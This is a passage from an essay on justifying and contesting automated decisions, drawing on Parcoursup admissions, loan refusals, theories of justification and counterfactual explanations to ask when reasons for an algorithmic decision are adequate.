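Suppose a law course and a psychology course have one place each. Law ranks Anna first, Ben second and Chloé third, while psychology ranks Anna first, Chloé second and Ben third. Anna receives both offers and keeps psychology, so law offers its place to Ben, who accepts, and Chloé gets no place. The result is stable because no course and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. Chloé would like either place, but each course has filled its place with someone it ranked above her.

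Given the rankings, this completely explains Chloé's result. But she probably wants to know why the law department ranked Ben above her, and publishing all the code of the national matching algorithm wouldn't tell her, because the algorithm takes the rankings as inputs. Universities set their own ranking criteria, which can differ even between departments. Some rank applicants by hand and others use local algorithms.

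Refused applicants often receive standard replies. About 23,000 a year appeal to regional commissions, and a single department may receive 500 to 1,000 further appeals. Staff don't have time to answer each one properly. The platform's help is mostly technical, and its designers point out that the platform complies with the law. According to Tajouri and colleagues, neither response addresses the main complaint. Many applicants believe that good students deserve a place on the course of their choice, and some object that they can't talk to anyone who made the decision.

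Admissions to master's courses, which use a separate platform, raise a worse problem. Tajouri and colleagues cite a 2024 book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, which reports that the rules forbid choosing master's students by their grades. One director of a law programme acknowledged that staff do so anyway. The platform then records a refused applicant's level as "satisfactory", compared with "excellent" for those admitted. This record hides the real reason for the refusal, so it isn't even a good explanation. One student who wanted to become a notary had a respectable record and relevant internships, and felt that nobody had considered her plans.

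The case study relies heavily on people who appealed and on their parents, so it doesn't show that most applicants reject the system. In a 2019 survey, 27 per cent of students found Parcoursup unfair. Some complaints are also impossible to satisfy. If 300 good students apply for 100 places, at least 200 will be disappointed under any rule.

### Does the recipient have to accept the reasons?

Tajouri and colleagues think that a justification must give the person affected reasons they can find reasonable. They base this on the work of Jürgen Habermas and Chaïm Perelman. Habermas, a German philosopher, held that people reason well together when they discuss a matter impartially and look for the best argument. Perelman, a legal theorist, held that an argument succeeds by winning the reasoned agreement of its audience, and that no argument is binding in itself.

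On this view, a bank can't justify a refusal just by quoting its credit policy. It has to start from something the applicant accepts and answer their objections. The justification succeeds if the applicant can endorse the reasons after thinking them through, even if they are still disappointed.

The notary student's case shows why this is attractive. If someone had discussed the refusal with her, she could have described her internships, and the university might have learned it had overlooked something relevant. By talking with her, the university would also have treated her as someone who deserves an answer, which it doesn't do by sending a standard letter.

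But people can accept bad reasons. Tajouri and colleagues themselves describe a company that automatically rejects job applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company claims to support the local economy, but its real aim is to exclude poorer people and ethnic minorities. Suppose every rejected applicant believes the company. If their agreement were enough to justify a decision, the company would have justified its discrimination.

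Requiring the company to be sincere would exclude this case, but not every unjust decision. Imagine a country where nearly everyone believes that a woman shouldn't borrow money without her husband's permission. A bank could sincerely give this as its reason for refusing a woman a loan, and she might sincerely accept it, but the refusal would still be unjust.

Defenders of the criterion could say that the reasons must be ones the applicant would accept if they knew all the relevant facts and could object freely. This version is more plausible, and it fits the references to what a "reasonable person" could accept. But it means that persuading the actual applicant isn't enough, and may not be necessary. The reasons have to withstand the facts and the objections. The applicant's agreement is only evidence that they do, and it is weak evidence when the bank controls what the applicant knows.

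*The Case Against Explainability* gives a further reason to be wary of agreement. It identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, letting people challenge them, respecting people's agency, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. A judge who has to write down reasons may think more carefully about the case, but a model calculates the same output whether or not anyone will explain it. The paper concludes that explanations of AI decisions mainly strengthen authority, which makes them dangerous because people or machines could use them to manipulate the public.

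A duty to explain can have more effect on the people who choose the model than this suggests. If a bank had to write "your address counted against you" in thousands of letters, its managers might decide to stop using addresses. But that effect depends on the letters being true, so it doesn't justify explanations designed only to persuade.

### Justifying a decision by a norm

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer use a different criterion, by which an explanation describes the system, while a justification refers to a standard outside it, such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues disagree that a justification always needs an outside standard, and think it also has to seek the recipient's agreement.

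The two criteria can conflict in master's admissions. If the rules forbid selection by grades, a refusal based on grades violates the norm even if every applicant accepts it, and many might well do so because they believe places should go to the students with the best results. An advantage of the norm is that an inspector can check a decision against it without asking whether anyone found the decision convincing.

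However, a norm can be unjust. A law requiring a husband's permission for his wife's loan would be an outside standard, so a bank that followed it would satisfy the criterion if any law were enough. Henin and Le Métayer also allow ethical norms, and such a law could violate those. But people disagree about ethical norms, so the bank may have to defend the one it relies on with the kind of arguments that Tajouri and colleagues want.

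An institution can also apply a good norm badly. To illustrate Henin and Le Métayer's view, Tajouri and colleagues imagine a lender that refuses anyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 45 per cent. A refused applicant replies that a new permanent job has raised their income. The lender answers that it must apply the same standard to everyone.

Suppose the applicant's debts cost 1,000 euros a month and the lender has an old monthly income of 2,000 euros on file, which makes the debt-to-income ratio 50 per cent. If the new job pays 2,500 euros, the ratio is 40 per cent, and the same rule allows the loan. The applicant is asking the lender to apply that rule to the correct income, so the lender can't defend the refusal by saying that it holds everyone to the same standard.

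### Contesting one decision

A decision about one person can therefore be wrong even when the rule is sound and the model is accurate. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the information people need to contest a decision differs from the information an institution needs to justify using a model. Developers and institutions have to show that the model is reliable and fair across everyone it affects, and experts can check their evidence. A person contesting a decision has to find the error in it, often without much help from the institution that made the decision.

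The paper defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone reviews the case, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

The Court of Justice's suggestion about different data may not help people find errors, because a company may mention a change that doesn't reveal the error. In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. She will discover the mistake if the bank tells her which ratio would have been low enough, because she can work out that hers already is. But if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, she may never find out. Showing her the data on file would be simpler, and the GDPR gives her a separate right to see it.

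Other errors are harder to recognise. In the paper's example, a model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't fit him. Even if the model is right for 95 per cent of people, he has good grounds to think he is among the other 5 per cent. To make this argument, he needs to know that the model used his diet and understand how his illness affects his iron levels.

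Discrimination can also escape notice when a company tests a model by changing one characteristic at a time. Suppose a hiring model gives three points for being white and three for being a man, and applicants need ten points for an interview. A Black woman who scores five would reach only eight if the company changed just her race or just her sex. Changing both would raise her score to 11 and get her the interview. With two such characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with ten there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023. A company that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the incriminating ones.

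The paper therefore proposes letting people ask the model their own questions several times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. A case worker might have thought to ask about Yaojun's illness. But this would cost more than sending an automatically generated sentence. Institutions would also have to limit the number of questions, because someone who asks enough could reconstruct the model or infer private information. People with more money and education might use what they learn to manipulate their applications.

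A small model makes this kind of investigation much easier. Someone with a copy of the loan tree can try as many changes as they like by hand. Sending the formula may not be enough to explain a decision to the applicant, but it can be very useful to a lawyer or case worker helping them contest the decision.
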